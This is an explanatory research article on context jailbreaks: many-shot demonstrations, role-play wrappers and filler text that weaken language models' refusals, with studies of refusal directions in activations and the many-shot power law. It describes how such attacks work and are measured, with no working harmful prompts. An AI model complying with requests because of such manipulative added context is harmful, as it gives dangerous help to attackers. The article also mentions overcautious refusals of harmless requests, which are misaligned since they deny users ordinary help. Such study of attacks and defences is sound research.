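# Jailbreaking by adding context: why extra text before an unsafe request can bypass refusal

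## What is a context jailbreak?

A context jailbreak adds text around a request to try to get a language model to answer it when the model would otherwise refuse. The added text might be a series of example dialogues, a role for the model to play, or a hundred pages of essays. The attacker changes only the input, not the model's weights (the numbers set during training). This is one form of jailbreaking, the practice of getting around the limits that developers train into a model.

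*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early formal definition of jailbreaking, in which a model refuses a prompt P and an attacker submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. In the paper's running example, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused a mild request to say which tools would cut down a stop sign.

A context jailbreak adds text around that one-line question about the sign without changing the question itself. The attacker might put forty invented exchanges before it. In each one, a user asks about a petty offence and an assistant explains how to commit it. The attacker might instead place the question inside a scene from a story, with a rule about how the reply should sound, or put most of a novel before it.

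*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) calls this a failure of invariance, meaning that the model behaves correctly on the clean prompt but added content changes its answer. In the paper's notation, the longer prompt contains the clean prompt verbatim. The paper's test attacks don't strictly fit that notation, because they reword the request as well as framing it, and many published jailbreaks do the same. An experimenter then can't tell whether the added context or the new wording changed the answer.

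### What the model receives

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens before it. A chat looks like two parties taking turns. Underneath, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains, the model is still continuing a single sequence of tokens. A piece of software called the chat template converts the messages into that sequence and inserts control tokens to mark the user's turns, the assistant's turns and the developer's standing instructions. The tokens that open the assistant's next turn, the assistant start, come last, and the model writes on from there. Without them it may carry on the user's message instead of replying. (A few formats have no separate marker at that point, and the reply simply follows the end of the user's turn.)

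The model receives the stop-sign question, the forty invented exchanges and the developer's instructions as a single sequence of text, and any of them can change the probabilities for the first word of its reply.

The context window limits how long the row can get. It holds everything the model can refer to while writing, including the reply itself, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post about an attack that exploits long inputs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 now take a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. That is about 2,500 pages, based on the same source's estimate of about 500 pages for 200,000 tokens. The developer documentation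 also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, which could affect long attacks.

Models learn to refuse through safety training. Developers take a model that already writes fluently and train it further on harmful and harmless conversations, showing it good replies and rewarding it for producing them, until it declines the harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Companies often add separate filters on the input and output, but the model's own refusals come from the same next-token computation as its other replies. Researchers have linked these refusals to a "refusal direction" in the numbers the model computes internally.

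In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour in response to its prompt, without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains five film reviews, each followed by a one-word verdict, and then a sixth review without one, the model will usually supply the verdict, even though nobody trained it on that layout. This is among the most useful things language models do, but a prompt can use examples in the same way to demonstrate compliance with harmful requests.

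### Three kinds of added text

The most direct kind of context jailbreak places examples of an assistant complying with unsafe requests before the real request. Each example question and answer is called a shot. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) studied prompts with a few shots, and *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) extended this to hundreds after context windows became long enough to fit them.

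Small numbers of shots do not reliably work. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, placed twenty harmful exchanges before each of 50 requests. A separate language model graded how specific and convincing the replies were. By its grades, Llama 2 answered none of the 50, Qwen3-8B answered one, and Vicuna, a weakly protected older model, answered 22, up from 12 with nothing added. The runs on Llama 2 and Vicuna capped the context at 2,048 tokens, which leaves about a hundred tokens per exchange, so they tested only a small amount of added text.

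A wrapper is the role, scenario and response instructions placed around an unchanged request. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong et al., 2026) lists academic research, coding tasks and fictional narrative among the common settings. Wrappers are short and contain no demonstrations, but they change what the request appears to be for.

Another kind of context jailbreak only adds length, using filler text that neither demonstrates nor asks for harmful behaviour. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) tested both real essays and meaningless dummy Latin at lengths up to 131,072 tokens. If filler alone can weaken refusal, some of what looks like the effect of persuasion or learning in the other two kinds may be due to length.

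Real attacks mix these types. A many-shot prompt is also long, and a role-play prompt may contain a sample exchange. Separating the types is still useful for experiments because each has its own control. Researchers can swap the harmful examples for harmless ones, remove the wrapper around the request, or keep the added text the same length but change its words.

The same benchmarks include three other attacks that should be distinguished from context jailbreaks. The most similar uses optimised strings. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a program to search for characters that, when added to a request, make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The resulting string usually reads as gibberish. Like a context jailbreak, it is added text, but it is found by a search and can work even if people can't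 understand it.

Prefilling puts text after the assistant start. Hugging Face documents it as an ordinary convenience that lets a programmer write the first characters of the answer, such as the opening of a data record, and have the model continue. An attacker can instead write the opening of a compliant answer. A context jailbreak puts all its text before the assistant start. It may ask the model to begin in a particular way or show invented assistant turns, but the model still produces the first word of its own reply.

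Repeated sampling adds no text to the prompt. Chat models normally pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1%, ninety tries give about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, with no jailbreak. A language model graded the replies for being specific and convincing, and by its grades half of the requests got at least one successful answer. In their main benchmark, with one try per request, none did. A context jailbreak that gets many tries per request should therefore be compared with the bare request given the same number of tries.

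### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and later papers still use them to classify attacks. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt can make a model's training to continue text plausibly and follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a model learns general skills from a much wider range of text than it learns safety from, so it can handle some inputs that it has never learned to refuse.

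The two explanations make different predictions about added context. If objectives compete, the effect should depend strongly on what the added text says. Text that makes refusing look like disobedience or an unnatural continuation should work, and text of the same length without this effect should not. The 2023 experiments tested this with instructions that ruled out the usual phrasing of a refusal. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 25% of 32 harmful prompts with these instructions, and to none when the instructions were reversed.

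If mismatched generalisation is the cause, a prompt could weaken refusal just by looking unlike anything in safety training, even if every part of it is harmless. Very long prompts would be a natural candidate. The study tested a prompt made of many unrelated requests in a row. With this attack, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers on 44% of the prompts and Claude v1.3 on 47%, compared with 3% and 0% for the bare requests. The explanation also implies that training on one kind of context gives little protection against other kinds. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, and also refused a harmless request in the same role-play settings, which suggests it was trained specifically against them. But for every prompt in the set, at least one other attack succeeded.

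These results concern models from early 2023, and the researchers had no access to the weights or training data, so they could confirm their ideas only indirectly. The two explanations also overlap. A list of unrelated requests is both unusual input and a set of instructions to follow, so either explanation fits it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the pair as a prominent hypothesis and the actual causes as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies "for research" framings under competing objectives and tests the other explanation by combining attacks that a model can withstand one at a time. The scheme has held up well as a way of generating predictions, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the model when a prompt succeeds.

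### Attack success rate and likelihood

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered under the attack. The judge, which can be a person, a search for stock phrases or another language model, marks each request and reply as a success or failure.

Researchers usually take the requests from a shared list. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with their optimised strings, has 520 prompts written by a language model. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 that all ask for bomb-making instructions. HarmBench is broader and more carefully built. It has 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve images, chosen because they would break laws or widely held norms.

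Two jailbreak success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens the common practice of comparing mismatched rates to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. Mazeika and colleagues found that even a mundane setting, the number of tokens the model may write before a judge evaluates its response, can change the success rate by up to 30%.

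A success rate also can't distinguish a hopeless attack from one that nearly works if the model refuses every time, since the rate is zero in both cases. Negative log-likelihood can show the difference. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer, so a lower value means the answer is more likely. Experimenters write a compliant answer in advance and compute its probability after the prompt, without having the model generate it. For an answer *a* to a question *q* after *n* shots, Anil and colleagues average −log P(*a* | shots, *q*) over many questions and many sets of shots.

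Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one short answer counts as compliance, and an experimenter puts 100 requests to a model once each:

| Added text | Probability of the compliant answer | Negative log-likelihood | Expected successes in 100 | Typical success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0001 | 0% |
| Some shots | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.01 | 0% |
| More shots | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1 | 0% |

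The attack has made compliance a thousand times more likely, but the measured success rate hasn't changed. Even in the bottom row, nine runs in ten would record no success.

In *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, Xhonneux et al. (2024) found that their in-context attack failed on Llama models, even though the examples made harmful output more probable. The probability then levelled off, and they judged those models safe even against very many examples. A rise in the probability of harmful output therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will eventually succeed. The probability is also measured for only one prepared text. Examples that teach the model the length and tone of that text will make it more probable, whether or not they make the model more willing to help.

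### Non-refusal is not harmful compliance

Early studies often counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. This test measures non-refusal, which can differ greatly from harmful compliance, where the reply gives the harmful help requested.

The clearest case is translation into languages with little training data. On three models, Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate with keyword matching, but 2.7% with a judge that scores usefulness. They then read 50 of the Vicuna replies and found that in 31, the model had only translated the request back into English.

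Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT to measure directly how useful a reply is. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply gets the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. They compared StrongREJECT and seven other judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of attack. String matching scored replies 0.48 too high on average, on the same scale. Its ranking of the attacks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), so the attacks it placed near the top tended to be ones that people found useless. The correlation was 0.85 for StrongREJECT and 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier, a model trained to judge whether a reply shows the named behaviour. String matching differs from human ratings partly because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, so a reply that isn't a refusal may still be incoherent.

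No single correction factor accounts for this. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which tested judges on 330 non-refusing replies from GPT-4o mini, human labelers counted only 73 as successful jailbreaks. But in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling, substantive compliance made up 69–95% of the non-refusals on three of the models. The choice of judge can matter just as much. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated sampling, a human audit found real harm in 14% of the replies that one judge had flagged on a small model and 79% of those the HarmBench judge had flagged.

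This affects some of the best-known results on context jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand as on topic or off topic, but did not score their quality. Anil and colleagues used a refusal classifier to measure their success rates. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) states that its word-matching screen does not establish harmful compliance.

Judges can also undercount successful jailbreaks. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested small language models as graders and found that they misclassified compliant replies as evasive, under-reporting success more than twentyfold. Wrappers with fictional or past-tense framings made this mistake more likely. On one set of replies, the small graders reported 0.0% compliance, while larger judges and human annotators found many compliant replies.

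## Where does a model decide to refuse, and what can added text change there?

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers it computes while reading a request. They can compare the numbers for requests it refuses with those for requests it answers, then alter the numbers and see whether the reply changes. Most evidence on how refusal works inside a model comes from such experiments. The experiments use open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

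### Activations, attention and probes

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises it in a series of layers. These numbers are the model's activations. In Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, each vector has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

Each layer adds its results to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. For the vector *x*ᵢ at token *i*, a layer makes two additions:

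*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + Attention(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ)

new *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ + MLP(*y*ᵢ)

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads. Each head scores the tokens so far, then copies a transformed version of their activations into the current token's, weighted by those scores. The MLP is a small neural network that processes one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

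In the first formula, token *i* draws only on tokens up to *i*, so text after a request can't change the activations at the request. Text before the request can change the activations both there and at the assistant start, which comes last, so a context jailbreak could work at either position.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a model's activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the request harmful if the total passes a threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the total measures how far the activation lies along it. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues used linear probing to find safety-related neurons across a model's layers, and built a detector of harmful text from them.

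*Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an open model, found that a probe's accuracy on familiar data is often misleading, because a direction can rely on wording or structure instead of meaning. Even if a probe does measure harm, the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the reply changes.

### The refusal direction

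The best-known experiment of this type is by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the request, up to the end of the assistant start. For each layer and each of these positions they computed a difference in means:

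*r* = (average activation over harmful requests) − (average activation over harmless requests)

This gave one candidate vector per layer and position. They then tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each type and kept the one that best removed refusal when erased and caused refusal when added, with little other effect on the model.

To add the direction *r*, they replaced each activation *x* with *x* + *r* at the layer *r* came from. To erase it, they replaced *x* with *x* − (*r̂* · *x*)*r̂* at every layer and every token, where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one. Erasing sets the activation's component along *r* to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

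In an example with invented numbers, activations have only two components. The harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1), so their difference, *r*, is (2, 0). Erasing the direction of *r* moves a harmful request at (2.8, 0.4) to (0, 0.4). Adding *r* moves a harmless request at (0.9, 1.2) to (2.9, 1.2), close to the harmful average.

Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 chat models from five families. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction made them refuse far fewer, and a separate safety classifier flagged many of the replies as unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In the largest model of each family, erasing the direction changed scores on three standard tests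 of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points, so it hadn't simply broken the models.

Arditi and colleagues also edited each model's weights so that it could never produce the refusal direction, then tested the edited models on 159 HarmBench requests. Llama 2 70B answered 62.9% of them when the prompt left out the developer's default instructions, but only 4.4% when it included them. For Llama 2 7B the figures were 79.9% and 22.6%, while the Qwen models' rates barely changed. So in Llama 2, ordinary text in the context could still prevent harmful answers after the refusal direction was gone. Further tests suggested that the wording of the instructions didn't fully explain the difference between the Llama 2 and Qwen models.

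They also ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B alone, with an optimised string appended, and with a random string of the same length appended. At the last token, the activations lay strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with the random string. With the optimised string, the activations looked like those of harmless requests.

The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally drew on the request, but with the optimised string present they drew on the string instead. Because the string came after the request, it can't have changed the activations at the request. Whatever the model had computed about harm there was still available, but these heads used less of it. This result comes from one string on one small model, and a context jailbreak that comes before the request could work differently.

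Changing the activations directly doesn't depend on redirecting attention in this way. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added and subtracted refusal vectors while holding every attention score at its original value. The vectors lost only 8.83% of their effect across three model families. They worked mainly by changing the information that attention heads passed on, and hardly at all by changing which tokens the heads attended to.

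### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues showed that erasing one direction is usually enough to remove refusal, but other directions might also work. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used an optimiser to look for them. The optimiser started from a random direction and adjusted it until erasing it made the model answer harmful requests but had little effect on harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

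They found working cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone is the set of all directions made by mixing a few basis vectors in non-negative amounts. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, and more of these worked poorly as the number of dimensions went up, especially in smaller models.

These directions might all affect the same mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. Erasing one of two perpendicular directions still weakened the other in later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues used a stricter test based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions pass if erasing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

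Several directions nearly met this condition and still removed refusal much more often than random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them at once raised the attack success rate, and erasing four together worked better than erasing the original difference-in-means direction. An optimised string could also suppress one of them, and such strings succeeded 36% of the time, so text alone can affect at least one of these directions. However, the search used the same target answers throughout, which may have kept it from finding more distinct mechanisms.

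*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of refusal features, plus category-specific features that shape the style of the refusal.

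Measuring activation along one refusal direction therefore doesn't fully show how a context jailbreak affects refusal. The added text might leave activation along that direction unchanged but reduce it along another, or reduce it along the measured direction in a model that would still refuse through a different mechanism.

### Harm at the request, refusal after it

The difference in means is also ambiguous, because nearly all the harmful requests were refused and nearly all the harmless ones were answered. The direction could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this and used "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) partly avoids the ambiguity by comparing refused prompts with non-refused ones, whatever their content.

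Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish how a model encodes harmfulness from how it encodes refusal. They had noticed that a chat model refuses far fewer harmful requests if the template tokens after the request are missing. This suggested that something needed for refusal happens at those tokens, after the model has read the whole request. So they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

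They first located two clusters of activations at each position, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. Then they took the cases where the model got it wrong and checked which cluster was closer:

| | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful cluster | Answered harmless cluster |
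| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless cluster | Refused harmful cluster |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises the objection that the later position might also encode harmfulness, with the model misjudging it in cases where the two groupings differ.

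To test this, Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to a harmless request made the model refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer with an agreeable word, "Certainly", if so and a negative one, "No", otherwise.

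When asked whether a request to make a cake was harmful, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". That unchanged answer is weak evidence by itself. The result for a harmful request is more informative, because the model first answered "Certainly" and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If that direction encoded harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. Instead it seems to produce negative or refusing words, whatever the question. In a discussion of the work, one of the researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" plotted for this test is the rate of answering "No", and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* accordingly uses the name "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does.

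Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts by which clusters their activations were closest to. The refusal scores were negative overall, meaning that the activations resembled those of requests the model answers, but the harmfulness scores stayed high for some types of jailbreak. A detector built from the harmfulness clusters in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The activations still contained the information that the request was harmful in many of the cases where the model answered it.

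### What different jailbreaks have in common

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) asked whether jailbreaks that look nothing alike have similar effects inside a model. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests with four models: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each type that worked well, they averaged the change in activations from the plain request to the jailbreak version to get a "jailbreak vector".

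The activation changes clustered by jailbreak type, so the model processed the types differently. The vectors for the different types were still fairly similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it processed previously successful jailbreaks of every type. This cut the average success rate from 100% to 14% or less for every vector on every model. The vector from an attack that uses a few examples cut it to between 0% and 7%, and the vector from optimised strings cut it to 0%.

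Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 57–71% of the jailbreaks working, so noise alone stopped some of them, sometimes by making the model produce garbled text. Subtracting the jailbreak vectors stopped many more and usually produced a clear refusal.

The vectors may share a part simply because each is the difference between a prompt the model usually refuses and one it usually answers, so they should all contain whatever separates refusing from answering. This agrees with the work on refusal directions, but it doesn't show that the jailbreaks caused the change in the same way.

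Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks lower the model's perception of harm. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks reduced the activations' similarity to a harmfulness vector, but the size of the reduction was not clearly related to how well the jailbreak worked. They took this vector from the token that marks the end of the request, in the region where Zhao and colleagues found a representation of refusal rather than harm. Because this token might reflect refusal, Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over the whole request.

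An earlier paper, *Representation Engineering* (2023), found by contrast that in 90% of successful jailbreaks the model represented the request as harmful and answered anyway, according to Kumar and Ahuja (2026) in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. Ball and colleagues note that the 2023 paper covered only two types of jailbreak. Both results could be right if only some jailbreaks keep the model from representing the request as harmful.

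### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averages over many prompts can hide such differences, so Kumar and Ahuja looked for the cause of each successful jailbreak separately. Their method, LOCA, takes a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then searches for a small set of changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak version that makes the model refuse again.

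LOCA changes activations only along directions that people can interpret. These come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, such as one that is active on requests for code. Each change replaces the value of one feature at one token in the jailbreak with the value from the plain request. LOCA estimates how much closer each possible change would bring the probabilities for the first word of the reply to those for the plain request. It makes the best change, recalculates and repeats.

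On Llama-3.1-8B, about six changes were enough on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even with 20. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine changes, Qwen3-8B about ten and Gemma 2 2B about twelve. In Llama's early layers, the chosen tokens were mostly in the user's message, but in its middle layers they shifted towards punctuation and the template tokens after the message. This fits the finding that refusal forms after the request, from information the model computed while reading it.

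One of the jailbreaks added a claim that Llama was in a special developer mode. Two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that is normally active after harmful requests, at the start of the assistant's turn. The other weakened a feature associated with requests for code, at a punctuation mark in the user's message. Kumar and Ahuja concluded that the added text had both suppressed a harm-related signal and made the request resemble a harmless coding task.

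Their analysis of the same prompt in layer 3 was less tidy. Bringing back the refusal took five changes, and the last one strengthened a feature typical of harmless questions, which shouldn't help. They think they probably misinterpreted that feature. LOCA also worked about as well when they chose at random which token of the plain request to copy from, which they found counterintuitive.

LOCA's main weakness is its reliance on the first output token. It counts a refusal as restored when the most likely first token matches that of the original refusal. This is a reasonable shortcut for most jailbreaks, but some successful replies begin like a refusal. Kumar and Ahuja describe one that opened with a refusal and then answered in a second voice, and another that opened with the numeral "I" where the refusal had used the word "I". The plain request and the jailbreak produced the same first token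 in 10% of cases in Llama and 5.5% in Gemma 2. In these cases LOCA has almost nothing to correct and would report success without changing the outcome. When the researchers judged whole replies for 50 Llama prompts, LOCA still beat the other methods.

Even a correct explanation from LOCA identifies only a set of changes that is sufficient to restore refusal. Because a jailbreak alters many features at once, undoing a different few might work just as well.

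### Two ways to fail

A model that answers a harmful request because of added text may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and failed to act on it. In both cases the refusal signal at the assistant start can be low, and in both cases adding it back can produce a refusal, so neither of these results can tell the two apart. An experimenter needs a separate measurement of harm, taken with the same request with and without the added text:

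| Test with the added text present | Harm not recognised | Harm recognised but not acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the harm signal at the request | Much lower than for the plain request | About as high as for the plain request |
| Restore the harm signal to its plain-request level | Refusal returns | Little changes, as the signal was already there |

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of this. It extracted harmfulness and refusal directions from Llama-3.1-8B and measured the signal along each in a late layer during three kinds of successful jailbreak. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, which is a failure to act on recognised harm. Hiding the request in code suppressed both signals. When the request was reworded until the model answered, the harm signal fell below zero, which looks like a failure to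 recognise the harm.

It is also unclear why the model answered the reworded prompts, since they activated the refusal direction. That direction alone therefore doesn't determine whether the model refuses. The layer matters too, because the harmfulness and refusal directions were fairly similar around layer 12 and separated clearly only in later layers.

Chua and colleagues then measured the first 32 tokens of the replies. Both signals came back strongly in the harmful answers to the persona and reworded prompts, and more weakly in those to the code prompts. A model can therefore fail to detect harm in the request and detect it only after it has begun to comply. A researcher who measured only the prompt would class this as a failure to recognise harm, even though the model also keeps complying despite the harm signal in its reply.

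Measurements like these may also be unreliable when the added text is long or strange. Researchers usually extract the harmfulness direction from short, plain requests, and it may not measure the same thing inside a role-play script. Hoffend (2025), in an exploratory study of Llama-3.1-70B, pointed out that a weaker signal in the late layers might only reflect the unusual structure of jailbreak prompts. Placing a harmless request inside the same added text would help check this. If the harm signal shifts by the same amount for the harmful and harmless requests, the model still distinguishes them, and the shift comes from the form of the prompt.

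## Why do many examples of compliance wear refusal down?

The best-supported explanation is that a model follows examples of compliance as it would any other pattern in its prompt. A few examples make it slightly more likely to comply, and hundreds can outweigh its safety training. Most of the evidence comes from the 2024 study by Anil and colleagues and later work that repeated parts of it.

### From a few examples to hundreds

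Attacks with only a few examples came first. In 2023, *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* put up to 20 harmful exchanges before requests from AdvBench. GPT-4 answered 1% of the requests after five examples, 46% after ten and 81% after twenty. Llama 2 answered 12% after five examples and 58% after ten, the most its context window could hold. The examples didn't have to match the request's topic.

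These figures are hard to reconcile with the zero that Nguyen and colleagues recorded for Llama 2, using much shorter examples and stricter grading. The 2023 study checked for refusal phrases and used a classifier, and people settled disagreements between the two. The effect of a few examples therefore depends a good deal on the set-up.

Anil and colleagues studied what happens as the number of examples grows. Their attack required API access, because chat apps like ChatGPT didn't let users insert invented assistant turns.

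The experiments used three sets of tasks. The first contained requests for harmful help in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The second contained yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third contained harmless questions, and the attack counted as successful if the model insulted the user.

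Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's main model in late 2023. Anil and colleagues summarise the result as no success with 5 shots and consistent success with 256. "Consistent" covers quite different success rates, though. These are the rates for harmful requests, where the longest prompts had 205 shots and ran to nearly 70,000 tokens:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
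|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The other tasks were much easier to attack. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight shots and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0 all gave the undesirable answer nearly every time after about 128 shots.

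Only the harmful requests directly test refusal. Questions about opera or guitars contain nothing to refuse, and answering "yes" on a personality test doesn't help anyone do harm. The near-total success on those two sets shows that examples can override the manner a model was trained to adopt, but overriding its refusals took more examples and worked less often.

The rates in the table come from a refusal classifier, so they may overstate harmful compliance. A separate part of the team partly addressed this by repeating the attack on 200 HarmBench behaviours with its own code. GPT-4 counted an attack as successful if the reply showed the harmful behaviour or clearly attempted it. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on Claude 2.0 for 31% of the behaviours, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack HarmBench had run on that model without access to its weights.

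### The power law

Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of prepared harmful answers. On all three sets of tasks, it fell with the number of shots along a curve called a power law:

E[−log P(harmful answer | *n* shots)] = *C*·*n*^(−α) + *K*

The left side is the negative log-likelihood, with E marking an average. On the right, *n* is the number of shots. *C* sets the height of the curve, which starts at *C* + *K* with one shot. The exponent α sets how quickly the curve falls as *n* grows. *K* is the floor that the curve approaches but never reaches.

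Suppose a model must answer a yes/no question with a single token, and "yes" is the harmful answer. With the invented values *C* = 10, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, the negative log-likelihood is 10/√*n*, and the probability of "yes" is *e* (about 2.718) raised to minus that number:

| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
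| 100 | 1 | 37% |

The curve is smooth, but an experimenter who counted only successes would probably see none at one shot, an occasional one at four and a working attack at a hundred. Refusal can therefore seem to fail suddenly at some number of shots when it has been weakening gradually since the first example.

The three constants affect the attacker's task differently. Doubling *C* to 20 raises the number of shots needed for a 37% chance from 100 to 400. Halving α to 0.25 raises it to 10,000. If *K* is set to 1, the probability approaches 37% but never reaches it. Researchers who test defences therefore want to know which constant a defence changes. In the 2024 study, further safety training mostly raised *C* and left α unchanged.

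When *K* is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the line could be extended to predict how many examples an attack will need. But the formula gives an infinite value at zero shots, so it can't describe the plain request. Anil and colleagues found some evidence for a modified version, *C*·(1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−α) + *K*, in which *n*_c is another fitted constant. This version stays finite at zero shots and fits the measurements better when there are few shots.

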